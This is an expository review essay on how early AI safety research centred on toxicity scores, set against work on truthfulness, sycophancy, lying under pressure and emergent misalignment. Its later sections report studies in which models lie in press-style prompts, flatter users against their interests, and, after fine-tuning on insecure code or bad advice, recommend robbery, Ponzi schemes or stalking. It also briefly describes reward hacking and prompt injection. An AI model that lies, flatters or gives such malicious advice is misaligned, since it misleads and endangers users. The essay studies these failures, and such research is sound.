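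Li and colleagues overstate their findings when they say they have definitively answered whether to filter toxic data. Their clean corpus, C4, had already been filtered with Shutterstock's word list, and 4chan is an extreme source, so they did not compare ordinary web text with and without a toxicity filter. They also used Perspective to grade the output. But one of their tests went beyond toxicity, using automatically generated prompts designed to make a model produce harmful answers. With strong steering, these attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the C4 model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites the study as a challenge to routine toxicity filtering, but describes filters on specific technical subjects as still useful.

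Filters in use still remove much text that people would keep. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters on web text, including Shutterstock's list and a classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. They asked two linguistics students to consider both the harm of keeping a sentence and the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the automatic systems disagreed on them, so the share for ordinary web text could be lower.

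### The 2026 replication

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) repeated the DExperts experiment with the smallest version of GPT-2. With one continuation per prompt, 4.2% of the untreated model's continuations scored above 0.5 for toxicity, and none did with DExperts. The 4.2% is compatible with the 48% that Gehman and colleagues had reported for 25 attempts. The repeated experiment used α = 1.5, a weaker setting than the original, because stronger steering made the text repetitive.

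They then tried ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements that express prejudice against 13 groups without using slurs. The steered model scored above 0.5 on 1.5% of continuations, which they call a robustness gap between explicit and implicit hate speech. But they did not run the untreated model on ToxiGen, so the result doesn't show how much DExperts helped. They also allowed 30 new tokens instead of 20, which gave each continuation more chance to become toxic. Because Perspective struggles with implicit hatred, as they acknowledge, the true failure rate could be higher.

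Steering with DExperts increased the time per continuation from 0.2 seconds to 2.0, and to 3.2 on ToxiGen. Surana and colleagues suggest that DExperts did more work on the difficult prompts and still failed. A simpler explanation is that the ToxiGen continuations were 30 tokens long rather than 20, which would raise the time from 2.0 seconds to 3.0.

By 2026 developers had less need for a separate detoxification method. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 in a small study, *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026). With non-toxic prompts, the version fine-tuned to follow instructions had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.22, against 0.35 for the version without that training.

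By then, the detoxification experiments had given the field a method that worked for other problems too. Researchers could choose an unwanted behavior, measure how often it occurred, change the training text or how the model chose its words, and measure again. Techniques also moved between subjects; the steering method that Li and colleagues used on toxicity came from earlier work on making models more truthful. Xu, Welbl and their colleagues published their critical findings on dialects and false alarms in 2021, only a year after RealToxicityPrompts appeared, and some of Xu's co-authors had helped build that benchmark.

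In most of these experiments, a method succeeded if it lowered the toxicity score. DExperts learned what to avoid from Jigsaw's labeled comments, and Jigsaw's classifier then scored its output. A model that had stopped mentioning gay people could rank above one that still mentioned them. A continuation that was false or helped someone commit a crime would also have passed if it was worded politely.

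## What early papers named and what they measured

The toxicity framing could have led researchers to overlook other dangers, in which case their papers would seldom mention fraud, deception or cyberattacks. Or researchers could have known of those dangers but tested only for toxicity, in which case the papers would contain many warnings about them and few tests for them.

### Counts of papers and datasets

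To count papers that used Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues searched three academic databases and found 768 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant or unavailable papers, they checked 397 in full and found that 229 used Perspective. They found 12 more by following citations, for a total of 241. Hartmann sorted the papers by hand. A language model then repeated the sorting, and its labels for type of use matched Hartmann's in 80% of cases. The team changed three labels after reviewing the disagreements.

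In 83 of the papers, researchers used Perspective as a baseline to compare with other detectors of toxicity or hate speech. Another 50 used it to study online discourse, such as incivility on Twitter, and 18 were critiques. The 61 papers that evaluated language models and the 29 that filtered training data make up 37% of the total. Most of the others concern what people write to one another.

A search for papers connected with Perspective can't show what share of all safety research was about toxicity. The 90 papers in the sample would be 30% of the field if researchers had published 300 papers on language model safety over the same years, but only 3% if they had published 3,000. The sample also leaves out toxicity research done with other tools. Most of the papers that Hartmann and colleagues rejected after checking them in full had used data from Jigsaw's competitions but not Perspective's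 scores.

Other researchers started from the word "safety" and did not list toxicity as an area of research. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted papers published from 1985 to 2019 in 11 areas, including fairness, privacy, value alignment (making a system pursue what people want) and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). Interpretability, the study of how a system arrives at its output, contributed most to the field's growth, while reward hacking received little attention.

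Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases in November 2023 for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by tracing citations from 11 influential works, screened a total of 2,783 and kept 383. They identified eight types of risk, none of which was toxicity. The most common was noise and outliers, which covers errors on corrupted or unusual input, and the least common was undesirable behavior, such as an agent tampering with its own reward. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, reports that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with human extinction, and that about two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete remedy.

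The search terms partly determined this result. The search would have missed a paper on detoxification that never used "safe", "robust" or "align" in its title, abstract or keywords.

The largest count depends just as much on definitions. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. This method identified 34 papers on AI safety and 318 on AI ethics for 2020. Silva defines safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and assigns most research on social bias to ethics. Silva divides the two fields into 39 topics, but toxicity is not one of them, so its share remains unknown. A forum post that used a similar method, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, found only nine safety papers at three machine learning conferences in 2019. From 2020 to 2022, the largest topic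 was adversarial robustness, or resistance to input designed to fool a system.

By these counts, most people who called their work AI safety were not studying toxicity. The claim that the toxicity framing narrowed safety research is more plausible for work on language models and chatbots, where "safety" sometimes meant the absence of offensive text. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan and colleagues, 2019), for example, was about training a classifier to catch offensive messages even when people tried to trick it.

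In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) counted public datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. They started with 44 datasets they already knew, added 51 that other researchers suggested after seeing the list online, and found 49 more by following citations. Their broad definition of safety included bias, toxicity, malicious instructions, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and power-seeking. Only 25 of the 144 datasets appeared between 2018 and 2021. Of those 25, 14 were about social bias, and 13 of the 14 covered gender.

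More early datasets were about bias than toxicity. But this count doesn't show how often researchers used each dataset. RealToxicityPrompts counts once in this review, however many groups reported results on it.

### Twenty-one risks

DeepMind published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) in December 2021, alongside its paper on Gopher. The report described 21 risks in six areas and marked each as "observed" or "anticipated". Toxic language was one of the 21. Five of the researchers had also worked on DeepMind's detoxification experiments, so the people measuring toxicity knew about other dangers.

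The table shows which risks had a common test by the end of 2022, meaning a public test that several groups had used on different models. The distinction between a common test and a one-off study is partly a matter of judgment.

| Area | Risks | Common test by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | stereotypes and discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; worse performance for some languages and groups | RealToxicityPrompts for toxic language; several tests for stereotypes; some comparisons between dialects |
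| Information hazards | leaking private information; inferring private information; leaking or inferring other sensitive information | none, though researchers had studied how much training text models memorize |
| Misinformation | false or misleading statements; material harm from bad information, as in medicine or law; leading users to unethical or illegal acts | TruthfulQA for false statements; none for the resulting harm |
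| Malicious uses | disinformation; fraud and scams; code for cyberattacks or weapons; illegitimate surveillance and censorship | none, though there were separate studies of disinformation |
| Human-computer interaction | treating the system as human and relying on it too much; exploiting users' trust; stereotypes in an assistant's persona | none |
| Automation, access and environment | environmental damage; inequality and worse jobs; harm to creative work; unequal access | none, though some developers estimated energy use |

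Only toxic language, stereotypes and false statements clearly had common tests. Some of the other risks would have been difficult to test by examining a model's output, which can't show, for instance, whether the model will put illustrators out of work. But a developer could have tested whether a model leaked private data or helped with a scam.

Weidinger and colleagues deliberately excluded risks from superintelligence and from capabilities they expected to be several years away, and referred readers to other work on long-term safety. They finished their analysis in the summer of 2021, which helps explain why their list of risks has no entry for a model that takes harmful actions on its own.

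Two years later, coverage was still patchy. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) used a revised list of six areas and collected every evaluation its authors and reviewers knew of up to October 10, 2023. They found 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping, but few or no evaluations of information hazards, threats to human autonomy, and economic or environmental harm. Even the evaluations of representation harms often tested the same thing, with 17% covering the association of men and women with particular occupations. The review probably missed some evaluations, but it is unlikely to have missed any in common use.

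### What model developers tested

Developers' reports on their own models allow a more direct comparison, because the same people describe the dangers and choose the tests. The table covers five well-known models and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Stanford's large comparison of models from many developers.

| Work | Dangers discussed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 release reports, 2019 | fake news, impersonation, spam, phishing, extremist propaganda, bias | how credible readers found the text; how well software detected it; bias; extremist text after fine-tuning |
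| GPT-3, 2020 | misinformation, phishing, fraudulent essays, bias, energy use | whether readers could recognize its news articles; associations with gender, race and religion; computing power used in training |
| Gopher, 2021 | toxicity, bias, and the 21 risks in the companion paper | toxicity scores; bias; performance by dialect; truthfulness |
| LaMDA, 2022 | dangerous advice, bias, misinformation, users' mistaking it for a person | workers' ratings of safety and of whether sources supported its claims |
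| InstructGPT, 2022 | following harmful instructions, misinformation, toxicity, bias | toxicity scores; bias; truthfulness; invented facts |
| *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, 2022 | a wide range of social harms, with a list of missing tests | toxicity scores; bias; fairness; disinformation; copying of copyrighted text |

OpenAI wrote its reports on GPT-2 and GPT-3 before RealToxicityPrompts existed, and much of its testing concerned misuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019), readers gave text from the largest GPT-2 model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, and text from a model about a quarter of the size 6.07. A detector that OpenAI trained recognized the largest model's text about 95% of the time. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that people could tell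 GPT-3's short news articles from human ones only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

The Gopher and InstructGPT papers came after RealToxicityPrompts, and both used toxicity scores. Neither repeated the earlier experiments on whether readers could recognize machine-written news. This fits the claim that the toxicity framing narrowed safety research, although both papers also tested for truthfulness and bias.

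InstructGPT is the clearest case of researchers describing a danger in general terms but measuring it through offensive language. OpenAI made the model by fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions, using people's ratings of its answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) says that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually did what users asked, even when this could cause harm in the real world. The researchers tested a version of this problem by instructing the model to be toxic, and it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 did. They did not run a comparable test with requests for scams or malware.

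Google tested LaMDA, its conversational model, for a broader range of harms. It wrote a list of safety objectives and paid workers to judge whether responses met them. The objectives covered slurs and violent content, but also unsafe medical, legal and financial advice, the promotion of illegal goods, and misinformation. The workers could judge harms that Perspective could not score. However, the results depended on Google's own raters and rules, so other companies could not easily compare their models with LaMDA.

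*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* was an attempt to make such comparisons possible. The Stanford researchers chose 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions and summarizing news, and seven kinds of measurement: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations. They also ran seven sets of more specialized tests, including one each for toxicity, disinformation, and memorized or copyrighted text, but none for fraud or cyberattacks.

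"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" made toxicity one of the standard properties to measure in a language model, which gives some support to the claim that the toxicity framing narrowed safety research. But the researchers included it because they thought developers neglected everything except accuracy. Most earlier benchmarks measured only accuracy in each scenario and left concerns such as toxicity to separate datasets, if they covered them at all. In the core scenarios, average toxicity was low and nearly the same for all 30 models.

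In their dialect tests, Meta's OPT model predicted tweets in White English better than tweets in African American English, at 1.51 versus 2.11 bits per byte (lower is better). The DeepMind list includes this kind of gap as a risk.

Testing was uneven even for ordinary abilities. Before the Stanford project, developers and other researchers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of its core scenarios. The original papers for Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model shared no test datasets. The lack of common tests for fraud or privacy was therefore part of a wider problem, and toxicity was unusual because several developers used the same test for it.

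### Early work on alignment and misuse

The best evidence against the narrowing claim is that prominent researchers wrote about other dangers throughout the period, some since before Perspective existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, appeared eight months before Perspective's launch. It used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking, supervision of tasks that are hard for people to check, unsafe exploration, and failure in unfamiliar settings. In a case of reward hacking, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. The paper greatly influenced later safety research, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used it as one of the 11 works from which they traced citations. But its examples were mostly about agents acting in an environment, and it offered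 little guidance on testing a program that wrote text.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for misleading news, impersonation, spam and abusive posts. It released larger versions in stages and published the largest in November, after reporting that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Abusive language was one of OpenAI's concerns, but the company worried mainly about what people would do with convincing text, even if the text itself was polite.

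DeepMind's *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, March 2021) applied ideas from alignment directly to language models. It pointed out that alignment researchers had concentrated on systems that take physical actions for people, and argued that a system limited to text could still do harm. If designers specified such a system's goal badly or trained it on unsuitable data, it might deceive or manipulate people, produce harmful content, or find loopholes in its objective. Toxic language fell under only one of these problems, harmful content. Kenton also helped write the list of 21 risks later that year.

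*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) came from a different tradition, concerned with present harm to people. It warned about the energy that large models use, training data that overrepresents dominant views, and readers who assume fluent text must have a meaning behind it. The paper also criticized the removal of web pages containing words on Shutterstock's list of "bad words", since this could silence LGBTQ communities online. These critics cared about abusive language, but they also wanted developers to choose and document training data carefully, which isn't necessary for a low toxicity score.

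Researchers even discussed the dangers of models that take actions. *WebGPT* (Nakano and colleagues, December 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that searched the web to answer questions. It considers whether a model with more access to the web might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. OpenAI thought the risk from its own model was very low, because the model could only send search queries and follow existing links.

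Some early studies tested for dangers other than toxicity. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini and colleagues, 2020) recovered hundreds of passages that GPT-2 had memorized, some of which contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. In *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown University tested GPT-3 on six tasks that a disinformation campaign might involve. The share of people who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by the researchers. Neither study gave developers a quick test whose score they could report for every new model.

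### Why so many risks went untested

Most of the dangers that later worried developers, including cyberattacks, fraud, manipulation and deception, were already in print by 2022. A possible exception is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that a model will follow them when it reads the text. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in September 2022, and the DeepMind list has no entry for it.

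Some of these dangers went untested for good reason. GPT-2 often lost track of its subject within a few paragraphs, so testing whether it could break into a computer network would have been pointless. This supports the rival account that researchers focused on toxicity because it suited the models they had. That explanation is weaker for disinformation, private data and dangerous advice. Models could already cause these harms by 2020, and Carlini, Buchanan and their colleagues had shown that researchers could study two of them. The claim that the toxicity framing narrowed research is strongest for these risks, which were known and testable but had no common test.

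Time and money probably explain part of the difference. Perspective was fast and free, while Buchanan and colleagues had to recruit people to read GPT-3's messages. A realistic test of fraud would need either people to deceive or convincing substitutes for them. If time and money were the main obstacles, the toxicity framing may have been less a cause of the neglect than another result of researchers' preference for automated measurements.

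Silva's figures for 2020 to 2025 suggest that the preference for automated metrics extended beyond toxicity research. About 94% of safety papers relied on such metrics and only about 1% studied people, compared with 69% and 11% of ethics papers. Silva considers safety research the narrower field because only 11% of its papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% in ethics. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract.

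Toxicity had a smaller place in the field by 2024. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) covered four main areas: value misalignment, attacks, misuse and autonomous AI. Toxicity was one of four topics under value misalignment. Röttger and colleagues checked the release documents for 29 leading models that year and found that three reported results on RealToxicityPrompts, eight on TruthfulQA and six on BBQ, a test of social bias. Thirteen reported no safety tests.

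Papers on more extreme dangers remained rare at the conferences Silva examined, even as the toxicity framing lost influence. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, but only 28 over those six years were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks, or methods of controlling a model that might be working against its developers. Conference papers are an incomplete record, since companies publish much of this work in their own reports, but the low number suggests that the toxicity framing was not the main thing keeping researchers from studying these dangers.

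## Experiments on harmful answers in polite language

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his mother takes the blood thinner warfarin and asks whether he can safely give her ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot answers, "How kind of you to look after her! Yes, ibuprofen is gentle and goes perfectly well with warfarin." But the combination raises her risk of serious bleeding. A toxicity classifier would give this friendly answer a low score. "Don't be an idiot, she could bleed to death" is far better advice, but the classifier would probably rate it as much more toxic.

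A polite answer is untruthful if it states something false, dishonest if the model asserts something that it represents as false, and sycophantic if the model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. Researchers can separate these failures by comparing the answer with the one the model gives when nobody has hinted at a preferred reply. The table shows four possible cases for the two drugs.

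| Answer to a neutral question | Answer in the conversation | Truthful | Honest | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | "safe", because the son hopes so | no | no | yes |
| safe | "safe" | no | yes | no |
| safe | "unsafe", because the chatbot's owner wants to sell another painkiller | yes | no | no |
| unsafe | "unsafe" | yes | yes | no |

In the third case the answer is true only by accident. All four answers could be equally polite.

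### Early tests, 2021 and 2022

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was the best-known early test of truthfulness. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies, and some people answer them wrongly because of a common misconception. If people often write that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, pretraining rewards a model for repeating it. Lin and colleagues called such errors imitative falsehoods and compared them to the offensive language that models learn from the web.

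The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging it to be truthful, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions. A person with internet access answered 94% of a sample of 250 questions truthfully. These scores counted "No comment" as truthful. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, which made up 21% of the model's answers and 87% of the person's.

Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

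The choice of questions could have exaggerated the problem. Lin and colleagues dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, leaving 437, then wrote another 380 without testing them on GPT-3. The wording alone might also have confused large models. To check, the researchers turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words. Larger models did better on these, so the form of the original questions did not cause their failures. Larger GPT-Neo/J models also did worse than smaller ones on the original questions, although the researchers had not selected questions that this family got wrong.

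TruthfulQA was also convenient to use because Lin and colleagues had fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 to grade answers, and its grades matched human judgments 90% to 96% of the time. Developers could therefore report a truthfulness score almost as easily as a toxicity score, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Avoiding offensive language was one part of harmlessness. The assistant should also politely refuse to help with dangerous acts, such as building a bomb, and take care when its advice could have serious consequences. Honesty meant giving accurate information, not misrepresenting its abilities or knowledge, and expressing the right degree of confidence, so that claims made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

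Askell and colleagues tested how well models could pick the better of two responses by these standards. A prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant improved the results, especially for larger models. Anthropic's next major paper on the subject, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), left the third aim, honesty, out of its title. It reported some improvement in honesty but described the work as "just scratching the surface of that problem".

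In 2022 Ethan Perez and others used language models to write tests of other models' behavior, including sycophancy. To test for sycophancy, researchers might ask the same political question once as a user who sounds conservative and once as a user who sounds liberal. A sycophantic model gives each user the answer they probably favor. According to *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the models that Perez and others tested did change their answers to appeal to different audiences.

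### Honesty and sycophancy since 2025

The TruthfulQA results no longer describe the best models. Ren and colleagues note that the effect of size later reversed, and still larger models scored better. A higher score could simply reflect greater factual knowledge, but developers often presented such scores as evidence of honesty.

The MASK benchmark measures honesty separately from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a fact, such as the American poverty rate in 2020, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, for instance in a press statement. The researchers also ask about the fact neutrally, several times. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, and it is inaccurate if the belief is wrong.

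Ren and colleagues tested 30 models available in early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models also often evaded the question, and no model they charted was openly honest in more than 46% of the examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but also to lie more. The rank correlation with computing power was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, on a scale where 1 means that two rankings match exactly and −1 means that they are exact opposites.

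Some of the MASK prompts ask for text meant to deceive other people, so some of the lies it counts are cases where the model obeyed a user with bad intentions. Evasion doesn't count as a lie, so a model could get a perfect honesty score by never giving a straight answer. The automatic grading also disagreed with human labels in about one case in seven. Still, neither a toxicity score nor a test of factual knowledge would have found these lies.

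Recent work on sycophancy has moved from facts to personal advice. A user might write, "I think I did something wrong", and a model might reply that the user did what was right for them. This contradicts what the user wrote but still tells them what they hoped to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models for this behavior on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the community had decided that they were. On average, the models took the user's side in 51% of these cases.

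They also gave the models 6,560 statements describing harmful or irresponsible actions and reported that the models endorsed 47% of them, but that figure covers only responses that clearly approved or disapproved. The median model gave a clear verdict on 1,432 statements, so endorsements made up roughly a tenth of its responses (0.47 × 1,432 / 6,560 ≈ 10%). The Reddit result is stronger evidence of sycophancy because it compares the models' verdicts with a human verdict on the same cases.

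In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about a point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more. The published version, by Cheng and colleagues (2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 people. Giving the chatbot a neutral, machine-like tone did not reduce the effect, according to The Decoder, so the harm came from what the chatbot endorsed rather than from its warmth.

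People's preference for flattery gives developers a reason to keep it, and training on users' ratings can strengthen it. But flattery also has other causes. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of models from five families, taken at different stages of training. After pretraining alone, every model already tended to defer to a claim in the prompt. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent at that stage but appeared in every model after later training.

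Training a model to sound nice can itself make it less truthful. Researchers at Oxford retrained five models to be warmer and compared each with its original version (University of Oxford, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, 2026). The instructions for rewriting the training answers called for empathy, reassurance and informal language but required every factual detail to stay the same (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, 2025). Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report that the warmer models were still up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs.

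### Insecure code and bad advice

These experiments treat tone and honesty as separate, or even opposed, but research on emergent misalignment suggests that they may sometimes be connected. In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws. The model wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered.

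In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each kind, they generated 6,000 questions with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and gave it 44 prompts, such as "hey I feel bored" and a request for quick ways to make money. Another model graded each response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent toward people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

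Training on wrong answers caused misalignment in every subject, while training on correct answers caused none. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong answers, which sounded competent and technical, had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect does not depend on damage to safety training.

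It is not obvious why a model would learn so much more than the task requires. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts surveyed before the results were known failed to predict them. The same paper found that a model can learn to give bad advice on only one subject, but that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution. So becoming the sort of character who gives bad advice may be a simpler change than learning to give it only about cars. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, proposed that fine-tuning methods that restrict how much of a model can change encourage this shortcut. The effect was strongest at an intermediate level of restriction.

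Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) stress in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that emergent misalignment also varies from one test question to another. It depends on the training mixture too. For *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers fine-tuned six models on half harmful advice and half ordinary chat, and only one became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time.

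### OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. As a language model reads a text, it represents each token by a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that learns to rewrite this list as a sum of a few features, chosen from a very large set:

h ≈ b + Σ aᵢdᵢ

Here h is the list of activations, b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, and aᵢ is how active the feature is. Nearly all the aᵢ are zero for any given token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the passages that activate it most.

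The autoencoder had 2.1 million features. Wang and colleagues ranked them by how much their activity rose after training on wrong answers, and took 1,000 from near the top. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations:

h′ = h + c·dᵢ

Adding a feature to the original model should make its answers worse if the feature helps cause misalignment, and should do little if the feature merely accompanies it. Ten features had a strong effect, and the strongest was number 10 in the ranking. The web passages that activated it most were mainly toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

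The increase in this one feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but this is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be because the researchers had picked their features partly by how much their activation rose in many of the same models. More surprisingly, the feature became more active when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, although the model still gave no misaligned answers on the 44 prompts. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of wrong answers reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

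Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining, including nasty ones. In their explanation, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the nasty characters because they make such advice more likely, and the model picks up their other behavior too. Some evidence for this came from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. After the researchers rewarded some of these models for wrong answers, the models sometimes described themselves in their working as a different character, such as a "bad boy".

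Strengthening the feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. So the "toxic" character and the tendency to say false things were partly separate, even inside the model.

Training on bad advice also made some features less active. Tom Dupré la Tour examined these in OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025. The feature whose activity fell most was associated with clear, practical explanation and was especially active at the start of the assistant's answer. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model.

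Later researchers found similar features in models from other developers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered aligned models to misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced the responsible features to web documents, many of them stories about villains and domination. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a direction in Qwen2.5 models that causes misalignment. Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose instead that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent, rather than just strengthening a bad one.

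The behavior is easy to suppress. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce misaligned answers from OpenAI's insecure-code model to 0.1%. But this may not remove the underlying misalignment. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who worked on both TruthfulQA and the original insecure-code study, Evans found that models treated in similar ways seemed aligned in ordinary tests but often misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the harmful training data.

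### Training a model to swear

OpenAI's models became misaligned after learning from harmful answers. In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, Hunter (2025) tried the reverse, training a model on answers that were offensive but not harmful. Hunter asked Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, to explain random Wikipedia topics. Another AI model rewrote the answers with frequent swearing while keeping the facts. Two models checked each rewritten answer for any other fault, such as hostility toward the reader, and Hunter kept the roughly 2,000 that passed both checks.

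Hunter fine-tuned one copy of Llama on the profane answers and another on the original polite ones, then asked both models the questions from the insecure-code study. The comparison was not exact, because the polite set also included answers whose profane versions had failed the checks.

The automatic grader was biased against profanity. It gave an alignment score of 10 out of 100 to a foul-mouthed but enthusiastic reply to "hey I feel bored" about the Svalbard seed vault. Hunter switched to another grader and told it that profanity was acceptable, but some bias remained. Hunter therefore read the 75 lowest-rated answers and judged ten clearly malicious and two merely selfish. One of the malicious answers included a demand for help tracking down a woman who had cut off contact. The copy trained on polite answers produced no malicious ones.

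Swearing was therefore enough to cause some real misbehavior, but 63 of the 75 worst-rated answers (84%) were neither malicious nor selfish. Most sounded like someone who swears a lot. A researcher who trusted the grader would have greatly overestimated the harm, as earlier researchers did when they relied on Perspective's scores for harmless text in African American English.

In a later draft, Hunter compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in six models. The directions for profanity and for openly malicious training data were similar to each other but almost unrelated to the direction for bad medical advice. When Hunter projected one group onto the other, the projection had a length of 0.236, so the groups shared about 5.6% of their variance (0.236²). This suggests at least two kinds of emergent misalignment, one more about manner and the other more about content.

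However, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models trained on different harmful datasets converge on the same direction. The profane and malicious models may also be similar partly because Hunter trained both, while other groups trained the rest. When a reader asked whether chance could explain the result, Hunter, who posts as Megasilverfist, acknowledged that only the medical result came from more than one training run.

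### Surface property or sign of character

The experiments give some support to the view that toxicity was a surface property that distracted researchers from honesty. They also give some support to the view that toxic language sometimes indicates a wider change in a model's character.

The first reading is right that a toxicity score can miss harmful answers written in polite language. Lies under pressure, flattery and common misconceptions are usually polite, and the Oxford study shows that friendlier language can make errors more frequent. Much of the data that caused emergent misalignment was also inoffensive, so a toxicity filter would probably not have removed the insecure code or the bad advice about brakes. The subtly wrong answers that sounded most professional did slightly more damage than the ridiculous ones.

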